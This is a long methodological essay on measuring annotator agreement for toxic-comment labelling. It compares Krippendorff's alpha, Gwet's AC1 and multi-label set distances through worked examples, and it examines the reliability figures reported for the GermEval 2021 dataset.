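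Using AC1 would raise the coefficient for the AnimalFarm images from 0.56 to 0.96. In a 2013 comparison based on ratings of personality disorders, Wongpakaran and colleagues, who included Gwet, found AC1 more stable than Cohen's kappa and less affected by prevalence. AC1 also changes less than alpha for the invented annotators who are right 90% of the time. When the toxic share falls from half to 5%, their AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76, even though the share of their "toxic" labels that are correct falls from 90% to 32%.

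Krippendorff considers annotators unreliable if they cannot tell cases apart, however often they agree. A sample must contain enough toxic and non-toxic comments to show that annotators can distinguish them. If nearly all the comments are of one kind, even perfect agreement is weak evidence of reliability. Artstein and Poesio agree, pointing out that when one label is very common, people who assign labels at random will agree most of the time and also be right most of the time. We can therefore tell whether annotators were paying attention only from how they use the rare label.

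Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1 measures something different from kappa, because AC1 compares observed agreement with expected *disagreement*. If raw agreement stays fixed, kappa therefore falls and AC1 rises as a label becomes rarer.

In their most telling example, two raters disagree as much as their label rates allow. With comments, this would mean that each annotator flags 10 out of 100 as toxic and they never flag the same one. They still agree on the 80 comments that neither flagged. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

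Vach and Gerke also question the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet's simulations, on which the claim rests, compared both coefficients with a "true" value derived from his own model, so it is unsurprising that AC1 came closer. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful as a separate measure with its own scale for interpretation, but they object to replacing kappa with it to get a better-looking result, and call such advice "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

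For toxicity data, the argument for alpha is stronger. People usually label comments to find the toxic ones, and AC1 is a poor guide to how well they do this because it can reach 0.76 when two annotators never flag the same comment. AC1's defenders are still right that a low alpha needn't mean careless annotators. In some other tasks, agreement on the common label is what matters. *Multi-Label Agreement* gives the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects, almost all of which should remain unticked. If the engineers inspected each part, their shared blanks are useful findings. The paper recommends choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting another beside it, so that nobody picks the more flattering one afterwards.

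### Where 0.80, 0.667 and "substantial" come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient against a threshold of 0.80 or 0.667. Artstein and Poesio trace both thresholds to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. He treated values above 0.80 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. A 1996 paper by Carletta brought the rule into computational linguistics, where many researchers adopted it as a target.

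Later uses of Krippendorff's thresholds left out some of his caution. Artstein and Poesio note that his original remarks about 0.67 were "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 he considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff explains that he wants reliable data because unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. This is a good reason to set a minimum, but it doesn't show that the minimum should be 0.80. The acceptable amount of unreliability depends on a study's conclusions and on how serious it would be to get them wrong.

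A fixed threshold is also much stricter for rare labels. Annotators can reach an alpha of 0.80 while disagreeing on 10% of comments when a label's prevalence is 50%, but on only 1.9% when it is 5%. If annotators are equally accurate on toxic and non-toxic comments, each can misjudge about 5% of comments and still reach 0.80 when half the comments are toxic, but only about 1% when one in twenty is.

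Landis and Koch published the verbal scale in 1977. It runs from "poor" (0 or below) through "slight" (up to 0.20), "fair" (up to 0.40), "moderate" (up to 0.60) and "substantial" (up to 0.80) to "almost perfect" (above 0.80). According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

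Researchers no longer attach the same words to the same values. Kaur and colleagues follow Landis and Koch and call their kappa of 0.65 for toxicity "substantial". Michelli, Tong and Shutova (2024), in *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use*, call an alpha of 0.77 "moderate-to-fair", though Landis and Koch would have called it "substantial" too. Under Krippendorff's 1980 rule, the metaphor labels would support tentative conclusions, but the toxicity labels would fall just short.

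The scale is even less suitable for AC1, and Vach and Gerke advise against applying it there. Agreement on the same AnimalFarm labels would be "moderate" by alpha and "almost perfect" by AC1.

Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". In their own projects, only values above 0.80 came with reasonably good annotation, so they suggest that threshold to anyone who needs one. But they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, because researchers have built useful collections of annotated discourse with values around 0.70. They want papers to report how many annotators took part, whether they worked independently and a full table of who chose which label, since an overall figure can hide disagreement about the less common categories. They would not make a minimum value a condition of publication. Artstein (2017) also wants agreement studies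 to help researchers explore their data, not just decide whether a set of labels passes.

### Six numbers instead of one

Such a table supplies everything needed to tell a rare category from a hard one. Apart from alpha's small-sample correction, a formula that Artstein and Poesio give for two annotators can be rearranged as:

α = positive agreement + negative agreement − 1

For the AnimalFarm images, alpha is 0.98 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.56. Different combinations of the two agreements can give the same alpha. When a label is very rare, agreement on its absence is close to 1, and alpha is close to the agreement on its presence. When a label is common and hard to judge, both kinds of agreement are mediocre.

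In this invented example, two annotators judge the same 1,000 comments for each of two categories. The intervals are approximate and treat the annotators as fixed.

| | Threat | Condescension |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say yes | 7 | 350 |
| They disagree | 20 | 300 |
| Both say no | 973 | 350 |
| **Alpha** | **0.40** | **0.40** |
| Prevalence | 1.7% | 50% |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 70% |
| Positive agreement | 0.41 | 0.70 |
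| Negative agreement | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 95% interval for alpha | 0.19 to 0.61 | 0.34 to 0.46 |

The first things to check when a category has a low coefficient are its prevalence and its number of positive judgements. "Threat" has only 34 positive judgements, so a handful of comments determines its alpha. Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two annotators who each use a label 5% of the time would both choose it by chance on one comment in 400, so five such agreements would require 2,000 comments. Few projects have that many comments labelled by more than one annotator, and the 105 in the GermEval 2021 reliability test are far too few for that dataset's rarer features.

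The next step is to compare raw agreement with the lowest value it could have taken. Two annotators who each flag 1.7% of comments must agree on at least 96.6%, so 98% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. For "condescension", the minimum is zero and chance alone would give 50%, so 70% reflects real but limited agreement.

Positive and negative agreement then show where annotators disagree. For "condescension", when one annotator chooses either label, another disagrees three times in ten. If each comment had a correct answer and mistakes were equally likely in both directions, each annotator would be wrong about 18% of the time. Annotators apply the label half the time, so rarity can't explain the low coefficient. The interval is already narrow, so labelling more comments would only confirm the low value. The researchers need to examine the codebook, or find out whether people simply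 differ over what is condescending.

For "threat", the low agreement is almost entirely on positive labels. Positive agreement is 0.41, compared with 0.70 for "condescension", but this measure also falls as a category becomes rarer. For the annotators who are right 90% of the time, it would be 0.82 when half the comments are toxic and 0.36 when 5% are. Quite accurate annotators could have produced the counts for "threat". If 11 of the comments were genuine threats, and each annotator found about four in five of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others, the expected counts would almost exactly match those in the table.

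Other error rates would also fit the data, and the interval is wide, so the sample supports few firm conclusions. The 20 disputed comments are few enough to read one by one. If most of the disagreements turn out to be slips, rechecking every flagged comment would remove many of the false alarms. If sensible people still disagree after reading the comments carefully, the category is hard as well as rare.

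A second test is to give the annotators a new sample with many more threats, found for instance by a keyword search. With the error rates just described, alpha would rise to about 0.65 in a sample that was half threats. If it stayed near 0.40, rarity could not explain the low value. The non-threats in the sample should include ordinary comments, because a keyword search also turns up near misses ("this traffic is killing me") that may be harder to judge than most. The higher alpha would describe only the enriched sample. The original 0.40 belongs in the write-up too, because threats are still rare among comments labeled as they arrive on a site.

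## Measuring agreement when a comment carries several labels

Annotators who can tick several labels give each comment a set of labels, such as {toxic}, {toxic, engaging} or the empty set. Researchers can treat each label as a separate yes/no question and compute one alpha per label, as *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) does for emotions, or they can compare whole sets and compute a single alpha.

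Computing a separate alpha for each label shows which labels have low agreement. It also suits the usual next step, in which a classifier learns each label from its own gold labels. A single alpha measures how consistently annotators assign the whole set of labels to a comment, so it needs a rule for partial matches. If one annotator chooses {toxic} and another chooses {toxic, engaging}, they agree that the comment is toxic but disagree about whether it is engaging. A set distance expresses this partial disagreement as a number from 0 to 1 and serves as the difference function in the formula for alpha.

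### Four set distances

Suppose the codebook offers three labels: toxic, engaging and fact-claiming. The four common distances give four different values for {toxic} against {toxic, engaging}.

| Distance | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 if the sets are identical, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Hamming | Labels on which the annotators differ, divided by labels available | 1/3 |
| Jaccard | 1 minus (labels both chose, divided by labels at least one chose) | 1/2 |
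| MASI | 1 minus (Jaccard similarity times an overlap factor) | 2/3 |

Hamming distance is lowest because it counts it as an agreement that neither annotator chose "fact-claiming". Jaccard distance ignores labels that neither annotator chose, so it compares only "toxic" and "engaging", and the annotators agree on one of the two.

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, multiplied the Jaccard similarity of two label sets by an overlap factor. The factor is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels. For {toxic} and {toxic, engaging}, the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, so the distance is 2/3. For {toxic, fact-claiming} and {engaging, fact-claiming}, the similarity is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so the distance is 8/9.

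Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, computed alpha with MASI for recordings that listeners could label with more than one emotion. They explain that MASI penalises a disagreement less when one label set contains the other because one annotation is then a more specific version of the other. That makes sense for "angry" and "angry and frustrated", but it fits toxic and engaging comments less well because an annotator who leaves out "engaging" has usually decided that the comment is not engaging.

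### Six comments and four alphas

Two annotators label six comments, this time with only "toxic" (T) and "engaging" (E) available.

| Comment | Annotator A | Annotator B | Exact match | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | E | E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | T and E | T | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | T | E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
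| 6 | E | T and E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Observed disagreement is the average of each column. Expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average distance between two sets drawn without replacement from a pool of all twelve sets. The pool contains {T} four times, {E} four times, {T, E} twice and the empty set twice.

| Distance | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.500 | 0.788 | 0.37 |
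| Hamming | 0.333 | 0.545 | 0.39 |
| MASI | 0.389 | 0.707 | 0.45 |
| Jaccard | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

With two labels, exact match, MASI and Jaccard differ only in the distance they assign between {T, E} and either {T} or {E}, which is 1 for exact match, 2/3 for MASI and 1/2 for Jaccard. These partial matches make up a third of the annotators' actual pairs (comments 3 and 6) but only 24% of the random pairs. Raising their distance therefore increases observed disagreement proportionally more than expected disagreement, and alpha falls from 0.50 with Jaccard to 0.45 with MASI and 0.37 with exact match.

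Hamming and Jaccard distance give the same observed disagreement, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.50 comes entirely from the disagreement expected between random pairs drawn from the pool. Hamming distance puts {T} half as far from the empty set as from {E}, while Jaccard distance puts it equally far from both. Random pairs often combine an empty set with a single label, but the annotators' own pairs never did, so Jaccard distance makes their agreement look better relative to chance.

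This ranking depends on the six comments. If annotator B had called comment 4 toxic, the distance for that comment would be the maximum under Jaccard but only half the maximum under Hamming. Alpha would drop to 0.18 with Jaccard and 0.23 with Hamming, reversing the ranking.

### Two empty sets, or two skipped comments

Neither annotator chose a label for comment 4, so the Jaccard and MASI formulas both divide zero by zero, and the distance needs a separate rule. The alphas above treat two empty sets as identical, with a distance of 0, which is right if both annotators judged the comment and found it neither toxic nor engaging. A distance of 1 would lower the Jaccard alpha from 0.50 to 0.27.

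An empty cell can also mean that an annotator skipped the comment. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide to alpha, says that an empty set means the annotator did not assign any label to the item, a description that fits both cases. If a spreadsheet records them the same way and the software drops them as missing, the results change a great deal:

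| Distance | Comment 4 is an agreement | Comment 4 is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Hamming | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| MASI | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With two labels and no empty sets, the Hamming and Jaccard distances are the same. In a real sample of comments, "none" may well be the most frequent answer, and dropping those comments would remove most of the evidence that annotators can tell an ordinary comment from a toxic one. A "none of these" button avoids this problem by making annotators record that no label applies.

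### The Hamming coefficient is a weighted average

A single alpha for all the labels is closely related to the alphas for each label. Tim Menzner and Jochen Leidner show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that a coefficient based on Hamming distance is an average of the coefficients for the separate labels.

The proof takes a few lines. Hamming distance adds up disagreements label by label, so overall observed disagreement is the plain average of the labels' observed disagreements. The same holds for expected disagreement. For any one label, observed disagreement equals expected disagreement times (1 − α), which follows from the definition of alpha. Substituting this into the overall ratio gives

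overall α = Σ wⱼαⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where αⱼ is the alpha for label j and the weight wⱼ is that label's expected disagreement. Apart from the small-sample correction, the weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is the label's prevalence. In the six-comment example, both labels have a prevalence of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.39, so the overall Hamming alpha is 0.39 too.

Three labels with prevalences of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.34 would get these weights:

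| Label | Prevalence | 2p(1 − p) | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.35 | 0.455 | 35% |
| Engaging | 0.27 | 0.394 | 30% |
| Fact-claiming | 0.34 | 0.449 | 35% |

For these three labels, a plain average of the alphas would give nearly the same result, but the weighting matters a lot when a rare label is added. A "threat" label with a prevalence of 1.7% has a weight of 0.033, or 2.5% of the new total. If the annotators' alpha for threats fell from 1 to 0, the overall coefficient would fall by only 0.025. A site that most wants to catch threats would therefore learn almost nothing from the overall coefficient about how well annotators agree on them.

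Menzner and Leidner also calculate the weights for two other models of chance. With Gwet's AC1, each label's weight is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the rarest and the most common labels count most, and "threat" would get 36% of the total. With PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for every label, each of the four labels would get 25%. They ask researchers to report these weights because they determine what the overall coefficient summarises.

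### Labels that nobody uses

Some codebooks list dozens of labels, many of which never occur in the overlap sample. Each unused label adds a shared blank to every comment. The six-comment example shows the effect on raw Hamming agreement and on the three versions of the coefficient:

| Labels available | Raw agreement | Pooled chance | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
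| 3, one of them unused | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10, eight of them unused | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

"Pooled chance", Menzner and Leidner's main version, is 0.33 where alpha is 0.39 because it draws from the pool with replacement, as Scott's pi does, while alpha draws without replacement. Adding a label that nobody uses does not change this version, because the label's prevalence, and therefore its weight, is 0. It does not change the alphas based on exact match, Jaccard and MASI either, because the label appears in nobody's set. AC1, however, gives such a label the largest possible weight and counts it as perfect agreement.

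In Menzner and Leidner's example, three annotators labelled four news sentences from a list of 31 kinds of bias and used only 11. Removing the 20 unused kinds from the calculation lowered raw agreement from 0.91 to 0.76 and AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65, but left the pooled coefficient at 0.23. Menzner and Leidner object to removing labels after seeing the results, though they don't regard either list as automatically correct. If every annotator really considered all 31 kinds for each sentence, the labels left blank are judgements and belong in the data.

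The AC1 of 0.90 in the same example should be compared with the lowest value possible there. When three people answer a yes/no question, at least two must give the same answer, so complete disagreement is impossible. Because the annotators seldom used most labels, raw agreement could not have been lower than 0.85, nor AC1 lower than 0.83. An AC1 of 0.90 is less than halfway from 0.83 to 1. The pooled coefficients for individual labels ranged from −0.13 for "political bias" to 1 for "faulty analogy", but four sentences are far too few to judge either label.

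### Simulated annotators

Menzner and Leidner also tested the coefficients on artificial data. In one set of runs, simulated annotators copied a hidden correct answer but flipped each yes/no decision with a probability of 10%, the same error rate as in the rare-category example. In another, they ticked labels at random, at the same rate as the hidden answers. Each row averages 540 runs, with 3 to 10 annotators, 20 to 100 items and 5 to 25 labels.

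| Annotators | Share of labels that apply | Pooled chance | AC1 | PABAK | Raw MASI similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% errors | 20% | 0.523 | 0.710 | 0.640 | 0.693 |
| 10% errors | 50% | 0.634 | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.817 |
| 10% errors | 80% | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.870 |
| Random | 20% | −0.007 | 0.529 | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| Random | 50% | −0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.547 |
| Random | 80% | −0.004 | 0.532 | 0.362 | 0.791 |

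Only the pooled version stays near zero whenever annotators tick labels at random. Menzner and Leidner acknowledge that this is partly because its model of chance matches the way they generated the random data. Still, annotators who only guess again score fairly high on AC1.

The last column shows that MASI can mislead when reported on its own. Annotators who label at random reach 0.79 when labels are common, while fairly accurate annotators reach only 0.69 when labels are rarer. This happens because sets that contain most of the available labels overlap even when they are chosen at random. Using MASI as the distance in alpha removes this advantage, because alpha compares the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance.

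The simulations used artificial labels that were unrelated to one another, whereas real labels may tend to appear together or to exclude each other. Menzner and Leidner list correlated labels as future work.

### Several labels because a text has several readings

An annotator may give a comment two labels because it has two properties, such as being toxic and engaging, or because it can be read in two ways, for instance as sarcasm and as sincere praise. Krippendorff and Craggs (2016) started from the second case in *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data*. They argued that texts often have multiple interpretations and that researchers had no practical way to measure the reliability of data that preserve them.

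Their coefficient belongs to the alpha family. Krippendorff (2006) shows in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units*, a technical note he revised in 2016, that it replaces alpha's single labels c and k with sets C and K, and the distance between labels with a distance between sets. A project that asks for one label on most comments and allows two on ambiguous ones can therefore analyse all its judgements together.

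Krippendorff and Craggs released software for the simplest case. *Krippendorff's Alpha for Multi-Valued Data* (Drake, 2026) documents mvalpha, a fuller package for the statistics language R that also accepts ordered and numerical labels. An annotator unsure whether a comment's severity is 2 or 3 could enter both, and the package would take account of how close they are.

The package handles the problem of comment 4 by coding a missing judgement as NA and a judgement that no label applies as NULL, for the empty set. It also returns the distance it used for every pair of label sets, so researchers can check how it scored {toxic} against {toxic, engaging} before they compare its result with a Jaccard or MASI alpha from other software.

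Its optional bootstrap recalculates only observed disagreement, as Krippendorff's note prescribes. Hughes gave this as one reason why intervals can be too narrow in small samples. The concern is at least as great here because three labels allow eight different sets, and a small overlap sample may contain some of them only once or twice.

### Simulating chance agreement

Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, instead count two annotators as agreeing on an item if they have at least one label in common, since many projects need only one final label per item. They study how sentences relate to each other, and one of their examples is "Ryan was decorating the Christmas tree. He was hanging the baubles." The second sentence can specify what Ryan was doing or describe how he did it, so an annotator who gives both labels is right.

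The more labels annotators assign to a comment, the more likely they are to share at least one by chance. With five equally common categories, two annotators who each pick one at random agree 20% of the time. If each picks two at random, they share at least one 70% of the time. A fixed estimate of chance agreement would therefore give higher scores to annotators who assign more labels.

Marchal and colleagues estimate chance agreement by simulation. For each item, a program draws a number of labels from one annotator's record, then chooses the labels according to how often that annotator used each one. It does the same for the other annotator and checks whether the two sets overlap. The overlap rate, averaged over many simulated datasets, is the expected agreement in the usual formula. In the five-category example, 90% agreement with two labels on every item gives about the same coefficient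 as 75% agreement with one.

They applied the method to 884 items that two experts had labelled with 19 categories. The experts had the same instructions, but one gave two labels to 11.4% of the items and the other to 65.5%. They shared at least one label on 79% of the items. The coefficient was 0.73 when the calculation of chance agreement left out the extra labels and 0.68 when the simulation included them. Another version, which also penalises labels that only one expert chose, gave 0.50. The experts could usually agree on one suitable label, but they often differed over whether a second one applied.

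For comments, that second label is often the one that matters. Under the overlap rule, {toxic} and {toxic, engaging} agree completely, so comments 3 and 6 in the six-comment example would count as full agreement. The simulation also draws from each annotator's own pool, as Cohen's kappa does, so the baseline includes differences in labelling habits.

The rule also does not cover comment 4, because Marchal and colleagues assume that every item has at least one label, and two empty sets share no labels to count. More generally, they leave out labels that both annotators omitted. Menzner and Leidner object that this treats agreement on a label's absence as if the label had never been available. They also find a simulated baseline harder to interpret than one from a formula.

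Marchal and colleagues have a good reason for the omission. Some coding schemes in their field contain more than 40 categories, and an annotator probably considers only the few that seem to fit, so leaving the others blank is not really a judgement. That argument is weaker for a codebook that asks two or three questions about every comment, because an annotator who answers "no" to "Is this toxic?" has made a decision. Separate alphas for each label or a Hamming alpha suit such data better than the overlap rule.

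The choice is less clear for a long checklist of insults, threats and slurs with a single "submit" button. Researchers could test how reliably a blank means "no" by asking some annotators to answer yes or no for every label and comparing their answers with those of annotators who used the checklist.

Marchal and colleagues also discuss augmented kappa, an older measure that splits an annotator's vote between the labels chosen. Two annotators who both choose {toxic, engaging} get only half credit for agreeing, as if one of the labels had to be wrong. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who agreed perfectly had an augmented kappa between 0.04 and 0.38. Augmented kappa is therefore unsuitable for comments that can be both toxic and engaging.

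### What happens on comments that are both toxic and engaging

None of these coefficients shows whether annotators disagree more about comments that are both toxic and engaging. In the six-comment example, each annotator gave both labels to one comment, and the other annotator gave that comment only one label, {toxic} in one case and {engaging} in the other. They never agreed on the combination, although alpha was between 0.37 and 0.50.

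A coefficient can hide whether disagreements are concentrated in toxic comments, as a larger invented example shows. In each of two projects, two annotators agree on which 30 of 100 comments are toxic but disagree on whether 20 of the 100 are engaging. In the first project, 15 of those 20 comments are toxic. In the second, only 6 are, as expected if the disagreements were spread evenly across all 100 comments.

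| | Disputes mostly on toxic comments | Disputes spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic comments:** both say engaging / disagree / both say not | 5 / 15 / 10 | 6 / 6 / 18 |
| **Other comments:** both say engaging / disagree / both say not | 15 / 5 / 50 | 14 / 14 / 42 |
| Alpha for "engaging", all comments | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Hamming alpha | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Jaccard alpha | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Alpha for "engaging", toxic comments only | −0.01 | 0.53 |
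| Alpha for "engaging", other comments only | 0.81 | 0.53 |

In the first project, the annotators do no better than chance at recognising when a toxic comment is also engaging. Neither the overall alpha for "engaging" nor the Hamming alpha differs between the two projects, because both depend only on the totals for each label. Menzner and Leidner acknowledge this limitation of the Hamming approach.

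Jaccard alpha does change, but it is higher for the project whose annotators disagree over whether toxic comments are also engaging, which is the more serious problem for anyone worried about mixed comments. Each such dispute adds only half a point of disagreement, because the annotators share the label "toxic". The same dispute over a non-toxic comment sets {engaging} against the empty set and adds a full point.

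The last two rows come from separating the comments by toxicity and comparing how annotators judged "engaging" in each group, which would reveal the problem. A coincidence matrix whose rows and columns are the four possible label sets is a useful first step because it shows which answers the other annotator gave whenever one chose both labels.

Low agreement on a combination of labels is weak evidence that the combination itself is hard to judge. If annotators match each other's "toxic" labels 80% of the time and their "engaging" labels 70% of the time, and agreement on one is independent of agreement on the other, they will match on both only 56% of the time. It is more useful to compare agreement on "engaging" among toxic comments with agreement on "engaging" among the others.

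That comparison can mislead because restricting the sample changes prevalence. Suppose 30% of non-toxic comments but only 5% of toxic ones are engaging. If annotators correctly judge whether a comment is engaging 90% of the time in both groups, alpha would be 0.60 for non-toxic comments and 0.25 for toxic ones. Researchers should therefore report each group's counts, with positive and negative agreement, beside its alpha. They can also draw a sample of non-toxic comments with about the same share of engaging ones as the toxic group, and check whether the difference in alpha remains.

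The result also depends on how researchers select the toxic comments. If they keep only those that both annotators called toxic, they lose cases such as comment 5, which one annotator called toxic and the other engaging. Each may have noticed only one aspect of a comment that was both, which is the kind of disagreement the analysis is meant to find. With three annotators, researchers can select the comments that one annotator called toxic and compare the other two annotators' labels on them, then repeat this with each of the others as selector.

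Selecting comments by how well annotators agreed on them is even worse. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.413 for all 27,854 of their recordings. When they kept only the 14,182 with the strongest majorities, alpha rose to 0.692, just above the 0.667 threshold. The listeners' majority choice matched the emotion the actor had been asked to express for 77% of these recordings, against 59% overall, so the remaining recordings probably were clearer. But because they were chosen for high agreement, the higher alpha doesn't show that the listeners would reach 0.692 on new recordings. Among comments, the same filter would tend to remove the mixed cases first if those are the ones people dispute.

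A sample also has to contain enough comments that are both toxic and engaging. If 35% of comments were toxic, 27% were engaging, and the two labels were independent, about 9% would be both, or about ten comments in a reliability test of 105.

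## The GermEval 2021 dataset: reliable features, overlapping categories

The GermEval 2021 comments come from the Facebook page of a political talk show on German public television. Risch and colleagues released 4,188 of them, 3,244 for training and 944 for testing. Users posted the training comments between early 2019 and July 2019, and the test comments between September and December 2020, about later editions of the show. The organisers did not split the comments randomly because that would have given the two sets similar vocabulary.

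Trained annotators looked for specific features in each comment, such as insults, sarcasm, arguments and proposed solutions. One feature was enough for a main label, so a single insult made a comment toxic and a single argument made it engaging. The public files contain only the three main labels, without the features or the individual annotators' judgements.

The codebook is unpublished, though available on request, so most people who use the data have only a line or two of definition for each feature. The GermEval (2021) task page labels one comment, a jibe that many children's mothers are at third-grade level at best, as engaging in a sample of the file format but as not engaging in a list of examples. The values in the file sample may be placeholders, but readers without the codebook have to guess.

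They also have less information about each comment than the annotators did. Annotators saw the discussion's topic and the writer's user ID, and they learned how the discussion had developed as they worked. Hildebrandt, Boenninghoff and colleagues (2021), in *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021*, quote two comments labelled toxic that look harmless on their own. One mentions "a nice VW Golf diesel", and the other means roughly "well, well, look at that". Presumably both mocked something earlier in the discussion. High agreement among annotators who had followed the discussion doesn't show that people who see only the text would agree.

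### Agreement on the features

Risch and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for each feature. This is a selection, in which the 2020 shares refer to the 1,092 comments that the organisers had before they reduced the test set to 944:

| Feature | Makes a comment | Share, 2019 | Alpha, 2019 | Share, 2020 | Alpha, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | toxic | 12.9% | 0.89 | 27.0% | 0.73 |
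| Discrediting | toxic | 11.0% | 0.83 | 2.4% | none |
| Vulgar language | toxic | 5.8% | 0.73 | 3.4% | 0.86 |
| Screaming | toxic | 5.0% | 0.88 | 9.2% | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | toxic | 3.2% | 0.83 | 13.3% | 0.76 |
| Argument | engaging | 15.5% | 0.72 | 18.0% | 0.80 |
| Personal experience | engaging | 3.8% | 0.86 | 2.3% | 0.69 |
| Empathy | engaging | 0.9% | 0.86 | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| Polite salutation | engaging | 0.9% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
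| Assertion of facts | fact-claiming | 31.2% | 0.73 | 31.4% | 0.82 |

"Screaming" means using all capitals at least twice, and "discrediting" means attacking the credibility of a person, group or idea.

Alpha runs from 0.69 to 1.00 across the fifteen features, so every one is above Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. Three features were below 0.80 in 2019 and six were in 2020. Dencker and colleagues' annotators, who judged whole comments as hateful or constructive, reached only 0.36 to 0.58. Narrower questions probably explain part of the difference, since checking a comment for capitals takes less judgement than deciding whether it is constructive.

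In the 2019 comments, however, the features with the lowest alphas accounted for many of the engaging and fact-claiming labels. Annotators found an argument (alpha 0.72) in 506 of the 865 engaging comments, and an assertion of facts (0.73) in 1,013 of the 1,103 fact-claiming ones. The feature with perfect agreement, polite salutations, occurs in only 30 comments.

Examples in *WLV-RIT at GermEval 2021* (Morgan, Ranasinghe and Zampieri, 2021) suggest why annotators disagreed about factual assertions. The definition of a fact-claiming comment requires a truth claim that someone could check. One comment with this label tells another user they have missed the core of the topic. Another comment, which calls six political parties neoliberal, capitalist destroyers of "our homeland", has only the toxic label. The first claim does not seem easier to check than the second.

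### What 105 comments can show

The alphas come from two overlap samples. Four annotators judged the same 105 comments from 2019, and six judged the same 123 from 2020. If the first sample had the same proportions as the training data, it contained about 33 comments that assert facts and 14 sarcastic ones, which is enough for a rough estimate of alpha. But eight of the fifteen features would each have occurred in about five comments or fewer.

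Empathy occurs in 31 of the 3,244 training comments, so a random sample of 105 would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Yet the alpha for empathy is 0.86. With so few cases, we can use alpha to infer how the annotators may have labeled the comments.

If all four annotators judged all 105 comments, they must have marked at least two as empathetic, because a single marked comment would give an alpha of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, as with the single casteist song segment. The simplest pattern that gives 0.86 is four marks on one comment and three on another. A fourth mark on the second comment would have raised alpha to 1.00, and one fewer mark would have lowered it to 0.78 or 0.66, depending on which comment lost it.

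The alpha for polite salutations could rest on even less data, since a single comment that all four annotators marked would give an alpha of 1.00. The annotators may well have been excellent at spotting empathy and politeness, but these samples contain hardly any evidence either way. The organisers don't say whether they drew the samples at random or added rare cases on purpose, and they report no confidence intervals.

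Anyone with the training file can also make a small check on labelling consistency by comparing the labels of duplicate comments. Bornheim, Grieger and Bialonski (2021), in *FHAC at GermEval 2021*, removed duplicates, which reduced the 3,244 comments to 3,226. Different labels on the same text would suggest inconsistent labelling, unless the words meant something different in another discussion.

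### Sarcasm and discrediting in 2019 and 2020

Between the two sets, the share of sarcastic comments rose from 12.9% to 27.0% while alpha for sarcasm fell from 0.89 to 0.73. Rarity can't explain the fall, because alpha normally rises when a label this uncommon becomes more frequent.

If the overlap samples mirrored the full data, two annotators disagreed about sarcasm on roughly 2.5% of comments in 2019 and 10.6% in 2020. When one annotator marked a comment as sarcastic, the other did too about 90% of the time in 2019 and 80% in 2020. Some of this change may be due to chance, given the size of the samples.

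Between 2019 and 2020, discrimination rose from 3.2% to 13.3% of comments, and discrediting fell from 11.0% to 2.4%. At the 2019 rate, about 120 of the 2020 comments would have been discrediting, but the table lists only 26. One person relabelled discrediting for the test data, so it has no alpha for 2020.

People may have written more sarcastic comments in the autumn of 2020. The larger team of annotators may also have marked remarks as sarcastic that the 2019 team would have called discrediting. This would leave the toxic label unchanged, because both features lead to it. But toxic comments rose from 34.6% to 46.2%, so either the discussions had become harsher or the annotators had become stricter. The published figures don't show which, but the organisers could have found out by asking the 2020 annotators to label a hundred comments from 2019 without seeing the earlier labels.

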